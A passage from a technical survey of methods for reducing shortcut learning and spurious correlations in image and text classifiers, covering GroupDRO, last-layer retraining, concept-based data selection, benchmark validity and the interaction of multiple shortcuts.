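where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In standard training, the 56 waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the total weight. In GroupDRO, they are all that counts for as long as their average loss is the highest.

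A large network can fit every training image, which leaves almost no loss in any group for this objective to reduce. GroupDRO therefore needs something to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, such as a strong penalty on large weights or a short training run. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

| Training | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, GroupDRO |
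|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits all images | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With a strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions make standard training worse, because a network that can no longer memorise the rare images loses accuracy on them in exchange for higher accuracy on the common ones.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. With the strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy on Waterbirds dropped by 15.4 points in the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and by 1.0 point in the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

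Just Train Twice does without group labels on the training set. Liu and colleagues first train a standard network for a short time and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second network on

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i \in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

with $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ above 1. A network that relies on the background mostly misclassifies birds on the wrong background, so its mistakes can stand in for group labels. If the first network trained for too long, it would fit everything and $E$ would be empty. Averaged over two image and two text tasks, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and GroupDRO.

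The crudest method discards training images until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 training images (56 from each of four groups). Even so, Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 89.1%.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues had found that networks with poor worst-group accuracy could still recognise birds on plain grey. If the backbone already encodes the bird and only the final layer misuses it, then replacing that layer should be enough. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

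1. Train a network on the biased data in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer, and use the backbone to compute features for a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to those features, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets of the held-out data and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning, and the retraining takes minutes.

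*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether GroupDRO produces a better backbone than standard training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for a standard network and 90.6% for GroupDRO. After the last layer of both was retrained, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. The gap also nearly vanished on the paper's other datasets, and retraining did not improve the best GroupDRO networks on most of them. Most of GroupDRO's success apparently comes from a better last layer.

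Earlier studies had reported that retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out set is unbalanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the training and held-out sets separately. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They argue that some methods that retrain without group labels still balance the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong. CBDebug's reweighting uses the same principle but replaces group labels with the scores of deleted concepts.

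Retraining only the last layer has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on images whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

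Some useful information may also disappear before the last layer, as Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments suggested. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) let the new classifier select features from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a skin-lesion dataset, though the second gain is within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds it fell from 92.8% to 90.9%.

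### Scores in 2022 and 2026

The first two columns of figures below are worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues listed in 2022. The last column comes from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). All figures are for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Waterbirds, 2022 | CelebA, 2022 | Waterbirds, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 74.9% |
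| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | – |
| Equal-sized groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | – |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 90.7% |

GroupDRO's lower score in 2026 probably has to do with tuning. Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training based on ordinary validation accuracy, whereas GroupDRO's best results come from tuning on worst-group accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still reports 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA for GroupDRO.

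Scores can vary much more than this. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% for standard training across settings. Its ResNet-50 results also differed widely from published values for the same methods, partly because it used a deliberately simple training setup and a different evaluation set. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

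On Waterbirds, concept-based methods trail those that need no interpretation. PIP-Net with CBDebug reached 79.4%. A newer concept-based model, from *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026), reached 83.0%, but methods that use group labels beat it in the same comparison. The paper says this is because those methods optimise almost exactly what the test measures. That is fair, but a developer who has group labels and cares about those groups would still do better to use the labels.

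### What each approach needs

| Approach | Group labels | Balanced set | A person's judgement of concepts | Pretrained feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Training and validation sets | No | No | No |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | No | No | No |
| Equal-sized groups | Training and validation sets | Yes, cut from the training set | No | No |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out set | Yes, a small one | No | No |
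| CBDebug | None for training | No | Yes, or a language model's | No |
| SHIFT | None for training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concept-based data selection (described below) | None for training | No | No | Yes |

Labelling groups takes more work as the number of images grows, while the work of judging concepts depends on how many concepts the model uses. For SHIFT, that meant judging 67 features, regardless of how many biographies were in the training set. To label groups or filter words, a developer must also know the shortcut in advance.

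### When the training data contain no counterexamples

The methods that need no interpretation all depend on examples that break the spurious correlation. If every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, GroupDRO has only two groups to compare, and using the background lowers the loss in both. The mistakes that Just Train Twice collects are only difficult images. Building a balanced set is also impossible, because the data has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

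Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 images of birds on mismatched backgrounds from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% for GroupDRO and from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining. Both did worse than standard training, which fell to 33.4%.

The backbone has probably learned the necessary features, since Kirichenko and colleagues' network could recognise birds on grey backgrounds despite never having seen a bird on a mismatched background. But there is no data to determine which of those features a new last layer should use. A person can supply that information by identifying the relevant concepts, which makes this the clearest case for interpretation. SHIFT succeeded in such a case, although deleting gendered words worked equally well there.

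Roder and Schweighofer create the missing groups without interpreting a model. They mark which patches belong to the bird in 287 images and train a small detector on them. The detector cuts the birds out of the whole training set, a generative model fills the holes, and they paste each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds. A network trained on these composites, with no real counterexamples, reached 92.2%. On a harder set of computer-generated vehicle pictures, the same method reached 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for standard training and 4.8% for GroupDRO.

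*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also reports more than 90% on a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation. Its method uses linear structure in the representations of vision-language models. Asking a large pretrained model to classify the birds works less well. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, CLIP scored 31.5%, and Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can follow instructions, scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background.

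Background swapping requires a developer to know that the shortcut is in the background and to be able to cut it out. A patient's age in a chest X-ray is not in the background and cannot be cut out. The case for interpretation is strongest when a cue is spread through the input or when nobody has thought of it yet.

### Choosing training data by concept

Concepts can also help before training starts. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, use them to choose a small training set from a larger one. A sparse autoencoder on top of a general-purpose vision network scores each image $i$ for thousands of concepts, and $x_i[c]$ is the score for concept $c$. The method then builds a subset $S$ by repeatedly adding the image that most increases

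$$F(S) = \sum_{c} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\Big)$$

The logarithm gives more weight to concepts that the subset still lacks. If each image with a concept scores 1, the first such image adds 0.69 to the total and the hundredth adds only 0.01. No person reads the concepts, even in the full method, which also gives an image credit for concepts found in similar images so that the subset does not fill up with unusual images.

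The formula favors single concepts, not unusual combinations of bird and background. But when Zhang and colleagues selected 10% of Waterbirds, 18.8% of the chosen birds were on the wrong background, compared with 4.0% in a random selection. To test whether the concepts matter or only the better mix of groups, they also drew subsets with the same number of images from each group as their own. The last column of the table shows how often a model classified a bird correctly on all four replacement backgrounds.

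| 10% subset | Birds on the wrong background | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Matched groups, random images | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Matched groups, easy images | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Matched groups, difficult images | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Concept-based selection | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

The mix of groups accounts for 11.4 of the 16.3 points gained in worst-group accuracy. On the more direct test of reliance on the background, it accounts for 26.6 of 28.9 points. So the selection weakens the shortcut almost entirely by finding more mismatched birds, much as Hill and colleagues' results suggest. The other 4.9 points of worst-group accuracy may come from more varied or more typical pictures of birds. The poor result for difficult images shows that the choice of pictures within a group matters.

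Finding mismatched birds without group labels is useful, but the method mainly reduces the amount of training data needed. Training on all of Waterbirds gave 80.1%, and no selected subset beat that. Kirichenko and colleagues list 89.1% for the 224 images left after equalising the groups, fewer than half as many as in the 10% subset, although the training setups differed. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs on misleading backgrounds, at least one older selection rule did better at every subset size. Zhang and colleagues also set the strength of the credit for similar images by comparing worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which requires group labels.

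### How far to trust the benchmarks

Waterbirds is an easy test for a pretrained network. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds images, fitted only a last layer to the balanced held-out set, and got 88.2%. With ConvNeXt Large, a stronger network pretrained on a larger collection, they got 94.0% without training the backbone on Waterbirds and 94.3% after training it. The larger collection's classes include many of the Waterbirds species. Their best results, from a version of this network with further pretraining, were 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, a larger improvement than most changes of method have brought. They warn against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of how well a method learns features.

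Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice and similar methods also need group labels on the validation set for tuning, so methods described as needing no group labels usually do without them only in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues say that virtually all methods in the field need these validation labels, and argue that anyone who has them should train on them, not just tune with them. A developer facing an unknown shortcut has no such labels and should expect lower scores than the published ones.

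Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that the dataset counts some landbirds as waterbirds because their species have similar names, and provides a corrected version. Many researchers still use the original, including Hill and colleagues, who mention the errors. A class list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still has the eastern towhee, a bird of woodland and scrub, as a waterbird. One species makes up roughly 2% of the waterbirds in the training set. Mislabeling one species hardly matters when methods score 60% or 80%, but at 97% a model may have to learn the mistake to do well.

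Method rankings also vary between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, a different method came first on Waterbirds, with 87.0%.

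They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions. Standard training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, they compare a standard model with one that gives all groups equal weight:

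$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{images, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{images, standard model})}$$

A high $K$ means that correcting for the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, and both datasets did well on all three conditions. It was −0.47 for NICO++, where something other than the shortcut makes the task hard, so the disagreement with Waterbirds is less surprising. It was only 0.18 for an indoor/outdoor version of MetaShift. If Enouen and Galhotra used a similar version, CBDebug's gains of about five points on MetaShift are little evidence of how well it handles shortcuts.

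Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that does best on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data. In five of eight trials, this did at least as well as choosing by the average over benchmarks. They also hold that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its gender labels are binary and come from outside annotators.

Waterbirds and CelebA each label one spurious attribute, which the developer knows in advance, so worst-group accuracy measures reliance on that attribute alone. If a CelebA model stopped using gender directly but judged hair colour partly by eye make-up, its worst-group accuracy would fall only to the extent that make-up correlates with gender in the test photographs.

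## Where reliance goes after one shortcut is removed

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset with two known shortcuts to study how remedies behave when there is more than one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, they report that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often seemed to increase reliance on the other.

### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues' dataset, UrbanCars, tests whether a model can tell city cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). They pasted each car onto a city or country scene and put another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. They match independently, so neither matches in only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%). The test set contains every combination equally often.

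The table shows each group's accuracy when a method had labels for one shortcut or for both. Besides GroupDRO, it includes domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each value of the labeled cue. Li and colleagues report each group's gap from the average accuracy, so the accuracies in the table are calculated from those gaps. The average weights the groups by their share of the training set.

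| Method | Shortcut labels | Average | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
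| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |

With background labels, both methods did better on misleading backgrounds and much worse on misleading objects. Object labels had the opposite effect. Yet the lowest accuracy in each row is above standard training's 28.4%, so a developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have seen an improvement in every case.

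Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes had the same problem. After one pass through the training images, a standard network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. The results of Just Train Twice therefore depended on how long its first network trained. Stopping after one pass raised accuracy on misleading backgrounds to 87.8% but lowered it on misleading objects to 82.6%. Stopping after two passes gave 71.3% on misleading backgrounds and 89.3% on misleading objects.

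Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, requires knowing what the shortcuts are but doesn't need labels for them. It alters one cue at a time in the training images and fits a separate last layer to each kind of altered image. Another small classifier sets each layer's weight for a given test image. Its accuracy was above 90% in every group in the table.

A similar pattern appears on ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to every validation image cut a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons. In networks with a retrained last layer, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 30 points after standard training and by 36 points after training on altered backgrounds or textures. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three images, and the evidence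 from UrbanCars is much stronger.

### Why removing a feature can lower accuracy

Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can do harm even when the core features fully determine the answer. They study linear models with fewer training examples than features, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do.

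In their simplest example, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With $s$, it can fit the example more cheaply by giving $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, since $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Its prediction is then

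$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The training data contain no information about $z_2$, but using the spurious feature $s$ implicitly gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. The correct weight is 2, so $\alpha$ is a better estimate than 0 whenever it is between 0 and 4, and removing $s$ then increases the error. If $\alpha$ is negative, removing $s$ reduces the error.

Balancing the data does not settle which case applies. If $S$ and $Y$ list the spurious feature and the target for each training example, and the rows of $Z$ hold the core features, the weight on the spurious feature is

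$$\hat w = \frac{S^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Y}{1 + S^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} S}$$

Balancing makes $S^\top Y$ zero, but the matrix $ZZ^\top$, which records how much the examples' core features overlap, can still make the numerator non-zero. Khani and Liang prove that for any $S$ and $Y$, balanced or not, removing $s$ raises the test error for some choices of core features and lowers it for others, unless the target is an exact multiple of $s$.

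Removing a spurious input also had mixed effects in small neural networks. One network predicted whether a person in a CelebA portrait wore lipstick, using the image and an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both lipstick and earrings, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for those with earrings only. These networks had only 1,000 labeled examples. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the difference between keeping and removing the spurious input shrank as the training set grew, as the theory would suggest.

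Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another. Suppose the only training example has a target of 2, and $z_1$ and two spurious features all equal 1. The fit with the smallest L2 norm gives each of the three a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the other's weight to 1.

Khani and Liang tested this by giving the lipstick network inputs for both hair colour and earrings, then removing hair colour. Accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings only. Accuracy also fell from 68.5% to 66.7% when a prediction counted as correct only if it was right for both settings of the earrings input. Both drops are small but in the direction the theory predicts.

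### An additive rule for each group

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a condition for when fixing one shortcut worsens a model's performance on a particular group. The theory concerns edits to training images that randomise a cue while leaving the label correct, such as giving each bird a random background. A shortcut is "covered" if the edits randomise it.

In the simplest version, a linear classifier trains on unlimited data by logistic regression. The core feature and each shortcut either agree with the label or disagree with it, independently of one another once the label is known. A cue that agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of training images has strength

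$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

which is 2.9 for a cue that agrees 95% of the time and 0 for a random one. Because the cues are independent given the label, their strengths add up. For a group in which the core feature is intact, the margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agrees}}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{misleads}}} s_j$$

and the classifier is right if $M$ is above zero. Alavi proves the same rule for classifiers that fit noise-free data with the widest possible margin, where a cue's strength is the square of its size in the input.

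Suppose the bird has strength 1, the background 2 and a watermark 1.5. The table gives the margin of each group.

| Covered | Neither misleads | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Background | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Watermark | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before any edit, the classifier is right on images where only the watermark is misleading, because the bird and the background together outweigh it (1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5). Covering the background leaves only the bird to offset the watermark, and the margin falls to −0.5. The worst margin improves from −2.5 to −0.5, but no additional images become correct. If the four groups were equally common, accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%.

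In general, covering shortcut $j$ lowers the margin by $s_j$ in every group where that shortcut agreed with the label. The group goes from right to wrong exactly when

$$0 < M \le s_j$$

With only two shortcuts, the remaining one must therefore be at least as strong as the core feature but weaker than the core feature and the covered shortcut combined. In the example, its strength is 1.5, which lies between 1 for the core feature and 3 for the combination.

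The lowest margin belongs to the group in which every uncovered shortcut misleads. It equals the core strength minus the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, so covering any shortcut raises it. Worst-group accuracy over all groups therefore never falls in this model. Partial coverage is enough for every group when

$$s_{\text{core}} > \sum_{\text{uncovered}} s_j$$

If the bird had strength 2 instead of 1, covering the background would be enough, because 2 is greater than the watermark's 1.5. Covering only the watermark would leave a tie between bird and background, which the theory counts as an error. To cover as few shortcuts as possible, a developer should start with the strongest.

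### Growing reliance or lost support

In Alavi's example, the watermark's strength is 1.5 both before and after the edit, so the classifier does not come to rely on it more. The group fails because the edit removed a cue that had offset the watermark. In Khani and Liang's example with two spurious features, the weight on the remaining one grows from 2/3 to 1. Either change can lower accuracy in the same group, so the accuracies in the UrbanCars table are not enough to determine which one occurred.

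If the model has only lost the support of the removed shortcut, strengthening the core feature or covering the remaining shortcut should help, and the first edit may be fine. If the edit has made the model rely more on another cue, a developer would have to check cues that seemed harmless before.

To separate lost support from growing reliance, one can change the remaining cue in the same images before and after the edit and compare how far the class score moves. Alavi's UrbanCars runs come close to this. With Just Train Twice, the accuracy gap for misleading objects widened from 10.1 to 16.4 points, but swapping the object changed only 13.7% of predictions, compared with 18.0% after standard training. This fits lost support better than growing reliance, although the number of changed predictions also depends on how strong the other cues are.

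Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, offer indirect evidence that shortcuts compete for influence over a model's predictions. They trained image classifiers with a background cue, a watermark cue or both, and tested them on images with misleading cues. The background hurt performance more than the watermark, and networks trained with both cues did better than those trained with the background alone. They infer that removing a weak shortcut could make a model rely more on a strong one, but this experiment did not remove a cue from a trained model.

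### Tests with two, four and eight shortcuts

Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. In training, the background matched the bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark did not match the bird. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did not match. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered.

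Under the rule, groups that differ only in a covered cue should have equal accuracy. With the background covered, accuracy was 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading and 93.4% when both cues were. The domain-independent rows in the UrbanCars table also show similar accuracies, 67.7% and 69.5%, after training with background labels.

In a harder test, Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to small photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Alavi then trained networks from scratch with each possible combination of shortcuts covered. Most of the accuracy changes between combinations were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the predicted direction. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

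Contrary to prediction, groups whose misleading shortcuts were already all covered lost 8.5 points on average when Alavi covered another shortcut. The networks often could not recognise the animal and had been getting the right answer from the remaining shortcuts. The same weakness limits edits to a trained model. Retraining only the last layer reached 19.0%, because the earlier layers had never learned to represent the animals well.

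With eight shortcuts, covering four of them reduced average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on the 15 groups where only the other four were misleading. Eleven of these groups got significantly worse and none improved. Worst-group accuracy was 0% before and after.

The rule explains this result well. Suppose all eight shortcuts have strength 1 and the animal has almost none. If $m$ of the uncovered shortcuts mislead, the margin falls from $8 - 2m$ to $4 - 2m$ when the other four are covered. The four groups with one misleading shortcut stay right, the six with two become ties, and the five with three or four go wrong. If half of the ties come out right, accuracy is 7/15, or 47%. (The same calculation gives 97% before the edits, higher than the measured 89.7%, perhaps because the original networks did not use all eight shortcuts.)

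### Wrongly accepted edits

Alavi also turned the theory into a training procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn):

1. Start with a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background or adding a watermark.
2. Measure how much each edit changes the model's class score, and keep those that change it more than harmless edits such as mirroring the image.
3. Audit 50 edited images of each remaining type, and drop the type if too many of them have changed the object itself.
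4. Retrain the network on edited images, and repeat until no new edit passes.

The audit matters because an edit can change the bird while the image keeps its old label. Each such mistake teaches the model to distrust the core feature. In the logistic version of the theory, every group stays correct only if the share of these wrongly accepted edits is below

$$\delta^\ast = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

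Here $p$ is the share of training images in which the core feature agrees with the label, $R$ is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, and $\sigma(R) = 1/(1 + e^{-R})$. If the core feature always agrees with the label and the only uncovered shortcut agrees 90% of the time, the limit is 10%. The limit rises to 50% if every shortcut is covered.

These limits were too high for Waterbirds. With only the background covered, 5% of wrongly accepted edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi then adjusted the formula for the small share of waterbirds in the training set, which gave limits of 3% and 21%. The adjusted limits match the results, but Alavi derived them after seeing the first prediction fail.

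Fitting every training image exactly is even riskier. In a simulation with noise-free data, one wrongly accepted edit among 1,000 examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalising large weights restored some robustness to such mistakes. On Waterbirds with the watermark, PEEL reached 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

An automatic check may not be a good substitute for the audit. Alavi also trained a network to generate edits and used CLIP to check whether the object was still recognisable. On Waterbirds, CLIP accepted 92.2% of the edits that had altered the bird too much.

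### Results with generated edits

PEEL's best results used exact edits, which Alavi could make because the test images consist of separate layers. A second version looks for shortcuts automatically by comparing images the model gets wrong, or barely right, with those it classifies most confidently. A language model suggests how their settings differ, and an image generator makes the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy, using exact edits where they were available. In those cases, the language model chose from a list of the dataset's known cues.

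| Dataset | Standard training | Generated edits | Exact edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | – | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 73.2% | – | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | – | 44.1% |

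Generated edits improved on standard training in five of the six rows, but they beat the best method that used group labels in only one. The generator rarely damaged the object, but it more often failed to change the shortcut. On the bird and car images, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits switched the background from one type to the other, though not every edit was meant to. The generator also could not reliably add or remove a watermark.

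On CelebA, the search identified gender as a cue, but the procedure could not edit it cleanly. In the first run, the audit rejected the direct gender edit because it often changed hair colour or the person's identity. Training on the remaining edits, for beards and a sports stadium, lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0%. In the other two runs, the audit rejected every edit, so the procedure returned the standard model.

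### Does the theory apply to internal edits?

All of these edits change the model's inputs. Deleting a concept from a bottleneck or ablating a sparse-autoencoder feature changes the model's internal features instead, which Alavi's theorems do not cover. One part of the theory still applies to a linear bottleneck that is not retrained. Deleting a concept subtracts its contribution from the class score, so the model can start misclassifying a group that needed that contribution to offset a misleading cue. The theory's reassuring results need stronger assumptions.

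The edit has to remove the whole cue. A random background carries no information about the label, but deleting a "lake" concept may leave traces of the lake in other concept scores. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that several parts of a network contribute to a shortcut, so an ablation in one layer may also leave traces elsewhere.

The remaining cues also have to be independent once the label is known. Suppose "sea" and "lake" have identical scores and agree with the label 95% of the time. Their weights should add up to about 2.9, and training with a small penalty on large weights would split that total evenly. If someone deletes "lake" and retrains the model, "sea" gets all of the weight and the model relies on the background as much as before. This growing reliance on a named concept probably explains why new background concepts appeared when Enouen and Galhotra retrained their bottleneck in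 the ordinary way.

A deletion must also not favour one class. In Alavi's model, a cue helps as much when it agrees with the label as it hurts when it misleads. But a "beach" concept might only ever raise the waterbird score, in which case deleting it would make the model classify more birds as landbirds on every background.

Finally, the edit must leave the core feature intact. If an ablation also removes part of the signal from the bird, the core feature weakens, and the remaining shortcuts may outweigh it.

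In Enouen and Galhotra's experiments, deletion without retraining lowered the post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Alavi's assumptions rule out such a drop, so at least one of them did not hold there.

### Tests that would reveal a shift

Developers should report the accuracy of every group before and after an edit, as Alavi recommends. In the example with the bird, background and watermark, the worst margin improves while another group fails, so a single worst-group score would not show that failure. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of shortcuts. Eight yes-or-no shortcuts give 256 combinations for each label, and most real datasets would have no images for many of them.

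Measuring the effect of each cue separately can reduce this work. In the experiment with four shortcuts, Alavi changed one cue at a time in each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and summed these effects. The sums predicted accuracy on groups with several misleading cues almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). Adding effects may work less well when cues interact, as a background and the shadows on an object might.

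The measurement should use the class score rather than changes in the prediction, because a prediction can stay the same when only one of several shortcuts supporting it changes. With eight shortcuts, changing one altered at most 1.3% of a standard network's predictions, because the others outweighed it. PEEL found no shortcuts in three of five runs when it used only changed predictions, but found all eight in every run when it used scores.

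Another test reverses a correlation, so that a cue points to the wrong label. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) does this with chest X-rays, using a different symbol for each of five diagnoses. In training, each symbol usually appears on images with its diagnosis. The symbol appears on images with the diagnosis in one test set and on images without the diagnosis in another. A model that relies on the symbol should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a similar reversal, with a cue that accompanies the positive label in only 5% of test cases. Its mitigation methods helped most when the training correlation was strong, so a test with a weak training correlation may not distinguish good methods from poor ones.

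For text, Ravuru and Srivastava use existing examples. They take texts that contain a suspicious phrase but for which the label it usually goes with is wrong, and count how often the classifier predicts that label anyway. They compare this with the rate for texts without the phrase. Running the comparison for every known phrase, before and after removing one of them, would show whether the classifier had become more sensitive to the others.

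A reversed test still requires someone to decide which cue is the core feature. Alavi proves that the training data alone cannot determine this. If one person regards the bird as the core feature and another regards the background as core, they will give opposite labels to every image where the two conflict. Any classifier's accuracies on those images under the two labelings add up to 100%.

Tests should also cover several shortcuts at once, including some the edit did not target. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which proposes a penalty on explanations, acknowledges that reducing reliance on some shortcuts can increase reliance on others. It argues that this problem arises mainly when people identify and mark the shortcuts. That may be right, but a test limited to the marked shortcuts cannot show whether people missed any.

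Reward models need a further check, because the language model trained on their scores can change what it writes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for long answers to a reward model's scores and trained a small language model on the adjusted scores. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, two problems that did not appear without the penalty.

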